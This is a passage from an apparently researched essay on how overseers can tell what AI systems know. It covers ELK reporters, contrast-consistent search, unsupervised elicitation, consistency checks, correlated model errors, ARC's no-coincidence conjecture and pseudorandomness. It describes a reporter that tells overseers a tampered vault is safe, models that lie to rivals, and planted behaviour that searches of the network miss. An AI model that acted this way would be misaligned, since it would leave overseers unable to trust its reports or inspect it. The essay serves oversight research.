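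The obvious method is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply right answers only for situations they understand, such as a clumsy burglary, so they train the reporter on those and hope its answers stay honest in harder ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. After a clumsy burglary, both answer that the diamond is gone. If an expert thief has tampered with the camera, the translator still answers that it is gone, but the simulator answers that it is safe. The training cases don't include expert thieves, so they don't favour the translator. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the simulator has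 an advantage because it copies their mistakes.

The same thing can happen to a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied language models that had learned to answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely. With allies, the true answer was always the one the model was supposed to give. A probe trained only on those cases had an AUC of 0.006 for truth when tested on the cases with rivals, which means it almost always ranked false answers above true ones. A probe trained on both kinds of case, with truth as the label, reached 1.000. The models had represented the truth in both kinds of case, but the first probe had learned something else. Training the second kind of probe for the vault would require labels for the cases in which the camera fools people, and people can't supply those.

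The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes looking for predictions that the model reached in an unusual way. This might expose tampering without anyone having to translate the model's knowledge.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), an attempt to find a model's knowledge without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

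For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers give the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and record its activations for each. They subtract the average "Yes" activations from the first and the average "No" activations from the second, which removes most of the difference due to the words themselves. A linear probe then turns the two results into p⁺, the probability that "Yes" is true, and p⁻, the probability that "No" is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

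[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time, which would also make the first term zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on the right answers. CCS sorts questions into two groups without determining which group's answer is "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored it both ways and kept the better result, so the scores used a little information about the right answers.

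"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also describes an attempt to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered incorrectly. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is what we would expect if CCS finds what a model knows rather than what it outputs. But the incorrect answers didn't mislead most of the models, so the evidence comes from only one.

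### Other features that satisfy the same loss

A low loss turns out to be no evidence of knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Let h be 1 if a question contains the word "banana" and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

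The probabilities are 1 and 0 for a question with the word "banana" and 0 and 1 for a question without it, so both terms of the loss are zero in either case. The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, even though it detects only whether the word is present.

The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this with experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

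In a more realistic test, the researchers added a character called Alice to each prompt and chose her opinion at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which probably made her opinion more prominent. In a third test, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs then predicted those wrong answers, although the runs differed only in their random starting values.

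The consistency requirement also seems to contribute little to CCS's predictions. Principal component analysis, which does not impose it, made much the same predictions. Both methods pick out whatever varies most between the two texts, and in the original experiments that was often the truth.

Burns hoped that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so that people could examine them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Adding more logical requirements wouldn't exclude these features, since those beliefs can be consistent too.

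### Methods since 2025

Internal coherence maximization, from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, has a model label a whole set of examples and searches for labels that fit together. The score is

α × (sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

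The method worked as well as training on the right answers for checking solutions to maths problems and recognizing common misconceptions. It also did well on a task at which the model was better than people, picking which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The model was right 80 percent of the time, the same as when it was trained on the true labels, while human annotators were right 60 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues could check this because the bloggers had stated their gender. They also designed a task to make the method fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's idea of a good poem.

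*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such successes through code length. Labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another have a short description, so the method has found a real pattern in the examples by Dennett's criterion, but that pattern may not be the difference between true and false labels.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how often that goes wrong. They didn't run Wen and colleagues' method itself, but they included a cheaper relative that produces labels of similar accuracy, along with CCS and an easy-to-hard probe trained on statements about which number is larger. No method was reliable on any of their three challenges:

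- **A more prominent feature than truth.** When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, nearly all of them sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.
- **Unbalanced examples.** When at least 99 percent of the training examples were harmless computer commands, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUC of 0.75 at detecting malicious ones. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use these examples, reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.
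- **Questions with no right answer.** The methods were about as confident about political value judgements as about maths.

Combining the methods helped only partly. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may represent truth more prominently. But an overseer couldn't confirm that without the right answers, so Canavan and colleagues warn that these methods can fail without anyone noticing.

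### Answers that contradict each other

Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, and check whether the system's answers are related in that way too.

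Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening. The Brier scores of the two forecasts add up to 0.61 if the event happens and 0.41 if it doesn't. Taking five percentage points off each forecast gives 45 and 55 percent, and the total falls to 0.605 or 0.405. The corrected forecasts score better whatever happens, so anyone could find the error in the original pair before knowing the outcome. The guaranteed improvement is tiny, only 0.0025 per forecast.

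Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the size of a contradiction by the profit that a trader could be sure of making by betting against it. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, this is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

The pair 0.5 and 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.010, which is the limit for failing a check. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 gets 0.057, although its sum is also 10 points away from 100 percent. The larger penalty makes sense because one forecast puts the chance that the event won't happen at 11 percent and the other puts it at 1 percent.

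Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, for consistency. For instance, rotating a board without pawns shouldn't change the rating, and neither should playing the only legal move.

| Change that should not matter | Positions tested | Rating differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
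|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning, but a zero percent chance after the move it had recommended for Black. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for bad positions revealed up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. KataGo's weakness also appeared only when somebody looked for it.

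The language models of 2023 contradicted themselves far more often. In 10.9 percent of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to a total more than 20 points away from 100 percent. On a check of conditional probabilities, 58.8 percent of its answers were strong violations. Prompting it to consider the opposite question reduced the negation failures to 2.9 percent but did not help with the other checks.

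Later models do better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores on two such checks for most of the models it tested. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still treats contradictions between related forecasts as a problem, such as between the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1 percent and the chance that the candidate wins by at least 5 percent.

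### Why consistency doesn't prove knowledge

A contradiction proves that a system has made an error, but consistent answers don't prove that it knows anything, because a false theory can also be consistent. Suppose someone reverses every answer of the seed network that was right 60 percent of the time. It is now right only 40 percent of the time, but its probabilities for sprouting and not sprouting still add up to 1. A system can also fail some logical checks and still know a great deal, as the chess network Leela does.

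Consistency can still be evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Forecasters that contradicted themselves less were generally more accurate, and the correlation was above 0.9 for one check of conditional probabilities. An overseer could therefore use consistency to make a first estimate of a new forecaster's accuracy, years before its predictions can be scored.

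The estimate becomes less trustworthy once developers train a forecaster to improve it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions, it passed the checks they had targeted but did no better on others, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports that both consistency and accuracy improved with a method that examines the forecaster's reasoning before reconciling its answers. That method can use evidence about the events that the probabilities alone don't contain.

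### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

A model may also represent a right answer that it hardly ever gives. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collect right and wrong answers to a question and give each one a score. A model's knowledge of the question, according to that scoring method, is

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

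An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Two answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gave eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Scoring the answers by the probability that the model Gemma would generate them put the right answer higher in three pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true did so in five, and a linear probe on its activations did so in all eight.

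Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe's K was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best external score (57 percent higher for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama). For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Control tasks show that probes can sometimes learn a task themselves, but that is a smaller worry here because the probe couldn't have learned who makes the B58 from training questions about other facts. The size of the gap between the probe and the external scores is less certain. The definition covers every possible external score, and the researchers tried only three. The probe was also trained on labelled answers, unlike the external scores. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy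 modestly, from 21.2 to 23.7 percent.

The method also needs right answers, both to train the probe and to calculate K. An overseer without them would have to train the probe on questions people can answer and hope it still works on the others. That brings back the problem of the vault, because the truth and what people believe are usually the same on questions people can answer.

### What agreement between models shows

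Separately built models may give the same answer because they have all learned the same facts about the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a similar proposal, made by Huh and colleagues in 2024. They suggested that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even if one model learned from images and another from text.

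Part of the evidence that networks' representations converge came from a poor baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. They corrected for this by shuffling which inputs they compared, to measure how similar two networks look by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs are close neighbours, but not in how close they are.

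That agreement is real, but it might come from similar training data as well as from the world. It also doesn't show that the models are right about any particular claim. Models often share mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same ones. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

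Shared mistakes undermine majority voting. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

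When models agree on an answer, their confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether it is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, although it compared them on only 46 questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the answer is

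p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 4 percent of false claims will be accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 8.8 percent.

Part of this shared error can be detected without right answers. If two models both accept the statement that 61 is less than 72 and also the statement that it is greater, they share an error, because the statements contradict each other. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers look the same as if they had agreed on a true one. On three sets of questions, 8 to 37 percent of what two models jointly accepted was false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2 to 11 percent false.

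Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the errors they shared. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' activations with one type of probe, using different families reduced the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. An overseer who wants fewer shared errors may therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from a less similar one.

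### Models that guess

Agreement is also weaker evidence if the models guess instead of declining to answer. The more often a model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong, the more reliable its remaining answers are.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first answers 24 wrongly and declines the rest, so 71 percent of its answers are right. The second answers only two wrongly and declines the rest, so 97 percent of its answers are right. Both know the same amount, but an answer from the second is far better evidence. However, an overseer needs questions with known answers to measure how often a model guesses, and a model that usually declines on those may still guess on questions that nobody can check.

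## Whether real structure can always be detected

If an overseer tries every available test on a system or a set of data and finds nothing, either there is no structure or the tests missed it. How strongly the failure suggests that there is no structure depends on whether real structure always leaves a trace that somebody could find with a feasible amount of work. Mathematicians have some grounds for thinking it usually does, but cryptographers protect bank transfers with structure they expect nobody to find.

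### Why mathematicians expect a reason

A number is normal if every string of digits appears in it as often as it would among random digits. For example, 7 would appear a tenth of the time and 137 a thousandth of the time. Mathematicians are confident that π is normal but are nowhere near a proof. Timothy Gowers (2023) points out in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that nobody has even ruled out that π's digits are all 0s and 1s beyond some point.

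Gowers is confident that π is normal because any bias in its digits would have a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, which show no sign of bias. More generally, he proposes that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

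If 3 made up 11 percent of the first million digits, for instance, it would appear 110,000 times, while random digits would give about 100,000, with a standard deviation of 300. The excess would be 33 standard deviations. Mathematicians would start looking for the cause, and they would accept an explanation that fell short of a proof. They have a good idea why primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave 1 below a given limit, although as of 2025 the proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

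Gowers also gives a warning example:

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

By much the same reasoning, anyone who stopped after twelve decimal places would conclude that this number is whole. The nines appear because the number equals 640,320³ + 744, which is whole, plus some extremely small terms. Gowers thinks π is a safer case. The run of nines lasted for a while and then stopped, whereas a bias in π's digits would have to begin after trillions of digits without one.

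### The no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) replaces it with a precise statement about circuits. The center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, hopes that everything surprising a neural network does has an explanation in the network.

A reversible circuit passes a string of bits through a series of small gates, none of which turns two different inputs into the same output. The whole circuit therefore reshuffles the set of all possible strings. In the conjecture, a circuit C works on strings of 3n bits, and P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

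With n = 5, the strings have 15 bits, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them end in five zeros. If the circuit reshuffled the strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 32 chance of an output that also ends in five zeros. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 1/32)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

(This treats the 1,024 chances as independent, but two inputs can't share an output, so the exact figure is closer to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.) At n = 10, the probability is already about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

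Some circuits have the property anyway. One that flips every bit turns an ending of 00000 into 11111, and anybody who looks at the circuit can see why. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that gives it away. Formally, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that takes a circuit C and an advice string A and meets two conditions:

- For every C with property P(C), there is an A, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, A) = 1.
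- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, there is no A such that V(C, A) = 1.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The advice string shows the verifier where to look. For the circuit that flips every bit, it might point to the last n wires, and the verifier would confirm that each goes through a single NOT gate. The conjecture requires only that the right advice exists, so finding it may be very hard. Without advice, the verifier would have to run the circuit on every input with the right ending, which at n = 100 means about 10⁶⁰ runs. Random sampling wouldn't help, because in a typical circuit only about one such input in 10³⁰ breaks the rule. The center had first considered circuits that always output 1, but a verifier could check for those by trying a few random inputs.

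### Why 99 percent, and who has to understand the advice

The 99 percent condition stops the verifier from accepting everything. If the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, an accepted advice string would prove that the circuit has it. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a search through exponentially many possibilities would find nothing, a short certificate could prove it. Most complexity theorists don't believe that NP = coNP.

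The weaker condition allows the verifier to make some mistakes. Suppose a circuit with n = 5 passes its first five bits on unchanged and scrambles the other ten with no visible pattern, without using the first five. Only 32 different cases then matter instead of 1,024, so the probability that the circuit has the property rises to (31/32)³², or about 36 percent. Some of these circuits will have the property for no further reason, so the verifier has to accept the five unused bits as an explanation. It will then also accept similar circuits that lack the property, which the weaker condition permits because very few random circuits leave five bits unused.

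The conjecture doesn't require that a person be able to follow the advice, because an algorithm reads it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* applies the same idea to neural networks. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm could use it to estimate how the network behaves. An overseer might then be able to predict a network's failures from its structure without being able to say what that structure is.

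### Reasons to doubt the principle

Mathematicians' experience may make the principle look better than it is. DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, notes that unless NP = coNP, a great many true statements have only exponentially long proofs. Suppose some even number with a thousand digits is not the sum of two primes. One proof would subtract each smaller prime from it and show that the result is never prime, but there are more than 10⁹⁹⁵ primes to check, and nobody would call such a list a good reason. A mathematician who came across such a truth would fail to prove it and move on. Mathematicians would then know mostly the truths that have reasons, even if truths without them were common.

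DeDeo also suggests a possible counterexample. The number of primes up to n stays below a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, for every n that anyone has checked. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the count must eventually overtake the estimate, and DeDeo sees no good reason for the crossing to come where it does. This is a weak counterexample, because number theorists know why the count starts out below the estimate, and the crossing had to come somewhere. His point about long proofs is more serious, but it applies less to the circuit conjecture, where the advice doesn't have to be a proof.

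In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former researcher at the center objects that some phenomena have no real explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words go together in its training text, and there is little more to explain. In a 2026 reply, the center accepts this for facts about data but maintains that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. Given a chess program and a particular opponent, an algorithm should be able to estimate how much losing the queen hurts the program's chances more accurately than playing out games would. On this view, there is an explanation for how the seed network turns a photograph into a forecast, even though nobody could derive from its weights that dull-coated seeds sprout more often.

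*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a former critic of this research who now partly accepts it, still predicts that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle will fail. Some reasons would depend on statements that nobody can prove, and others would be visible only to someone with a secret key.

### Later work on the conjecture

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, try to replace the circuits with neural networks. For this they need random networks that behave like random functions, so that a rare property would count as a coincidence. They find that it depends on the activation function σ, which each unit applies to its total before passing it on. With suitable settings, a very wide random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when σ is nonlinear and

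E[σ(z)] = 0,

where z follows the standard bell curve. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails because its average is about 0.40. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.61 after one ReLU layer and 0.68 after two, so the network treats them more and more alike. Subtracting the average from ReLU changes these figures to 0.43 and 0.36, and the correlation keeps falling toward zero.

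Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a test case, where the rare property is that none of a given set of inputs produces an all-negative output. They would take the conjecture, if true, as evidence that rare behaviour creates detectable structure, and if it is false, they would expect AI models to contain inscrutable circuits too. Their result covers random networks, not trained ones, and usually requires width that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

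The figure of 99 percent may matter less than it seems. Under an extra assumption, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows how to turn a verifier that wrongly accepts 1 percent of circuits into one that wrongly accepts as few as we like. The method translates each accepted circuit into a new one and runs the verifier again. Circuits with the property always pass this second check, while wrongly accepted ones may fail it. The extra assumption is that each round catches at least a fixed share δ of the remaining mistakes. After m rounds, the error is at most

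0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ,

so if δ is 10 percent, 22 rounds bring it below 0.1 percent. The verifier may become enormously slower as the error shrinks, so this doesn't lead all the way to NP = coNP. The post's writer is inclined to think that the conjecture is false. One of its proponents replied that the stronger version also seemed plausible, but did not see why the extra assumption should hold.

The conjecture would be hard to prove or refute. It is true if NP = coNP, so refuting it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. A proof may not exist. The Alignment Research Center doubts that the usual axioms of mathematics could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

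The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) still treats the principle as a working belief. By then, the center had an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights, with less computation than running the network on random inputs. The algorithm works on average over random weights, but a trained network's average output may be far from the estimate. If it is, the principle implies that there must be a structural reason. The center did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this, and the writer says that continued failure to find good examples would be a serious warning sign.

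### Structure that looks like noise

A pseudorandom generator G is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. JAX, a software library for machine learning, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A seed of 128 bits might produce a million bits in this way. Anyone who has the program and the seed can predict every one of them, but the string is supposed to look random to everyone else. Formally, let s be a random seed of k bits, u a truly random string as long as the output, and D any polynomial-time test that answers 1 or 0. The test's advantage is

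ε(k) = |Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|,

and G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every such test, this shrinks faster than one over any power of k. Equivalently, no polynomial-time method can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss.

Finzi and colleagues calculated what this implies for time-bounded entropy (H), the part of the data that an observer can't predict, and for epiplexity (S), the structure that the observer can extract. By their Theorem 9, if the output has n bits and the observer has polynomial time,

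n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G(s)) ≤ n + c

and S(G(s)) ≤ c + nε(k),

where c is a constant. As an illustration, let n be a million and ε(k) one in a billion. The term nε(k) is then only 0.001, so the best feasible model saves about 2 bits out of a million and finds almost no structure. For an observer with unlimited time, the entropy is just the 128 bits of the seed. Dennett's criterion makes this pattern real, since a short description exists, but no feasible compression program will find it.

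The theorem holds because no fast test can tell the generator's output from truly random strings. A compression program can shorten at most about one in a million truly random strings by 20 bits or more. If a fast program regularly shortened the generator's output by that much, checking how much a string shrank would be a fast way to tell the two apart.

What counts as noise depends on the observer's computing power. If the seed had only 40 bits, a computer trying a billion seeds per second would find it within about 18 minutes. If it had 128 bits, a computer trying a trillion seeds per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

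Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying large primes seems to be. Assumptions that a problem is hard can fail, as several famous ones about 3SUM, shortest paths and 3-SAT did in 2026. But those results fall well short of the polynomial-time attack that would rule out pseudorandom generators.

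Cryptographic results also show that somebody can plant behaviour that no efficient search of the finished neural network will find. The Alignment Research Center hopes to get around such problems by watching a network throughout training and recording new structure as it forms.

These limits apply more to searching data or weights than to testing a system's answers. A system that had the seed could predict a thousand bits in a row, and a blind test would reveal that knowledge at once, even though nobody could have found the pattern in the data. A blind test can still miss knowledge that affects only the answers to questions nobody thinks to ask.

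### What a failed search is worth

One success can establish that a system knows something, whereas a failure shows only that the system probably doesn't know anything that this search would have found. A failed test multiplies the odds that there is something to find by

(1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate),

where power is the chance of detecting real knowledge and the false-alarm rate is the chance that a guesser passes.

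Suppose an overseer thinks a system is equally likely to be guessing or to be right 60 percent of the time. On the 20-question test with a pass mark of 15, a pass raises the probability that the system knows something from 50 to 86 percent. A failure lowers it only to 47 percent, because a system that is right 60 percent of the time would usually fail too. On the 150-question test with a pass mark of 86, a failure lowers it to about 19 percent. But if a system with knowledge would be right only 51 percent of the time, failing the longer test lowers the probability only to 49 percent.

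With a pseudorandom string, every fast test gives a positive result almost equally often with or without a pattern. The power is then almost equal to the false-alarm rate, the fraction is close to 1, and failing to detect a pattern is almost no evidence that there isn't one. In more ordinary cases the overseer usually doesn't know the power, because nobody can calculate the chance of detecting a pattern without a description of it.

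An overseer can get some idea of how well a search detects real structure by running it on a case where the answer is known. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula in their orbit network's predicted forces, they found only nonsense. The same search found Newton's law in the predictions of a simple program that had the true masses and positions, so the nonsense was evidence about the network. This check works only for the kind of structure that the researchers put into the known case.

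Failures to find structure also count for more when there is reason to think a search would have found it by now, as with the digits of π. Gowers makes a similar point about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers had found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but some patterns in number theory break only at enormous numbers. He finds it much more convincing that the number of ways to write an even number as such a sum tends to grow, and closely matches what we would expect if the primes were random. The search therefore wasn't coming close to an exception. KataGo's years of ordinary games gave no similar grounds for confidence about the ring positions.

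A search is most conclusive when it covers every relevant input. With n = 5, an overseer can run a circuit on all 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros. If none of the outputs also end in five zeros, the circuit has the property. With n = 100, a trillion runs without an output ending in 100 zeros would be almost no evidence of the property, because a typical circuit produces such an output only about once in 10³⁰ runs.
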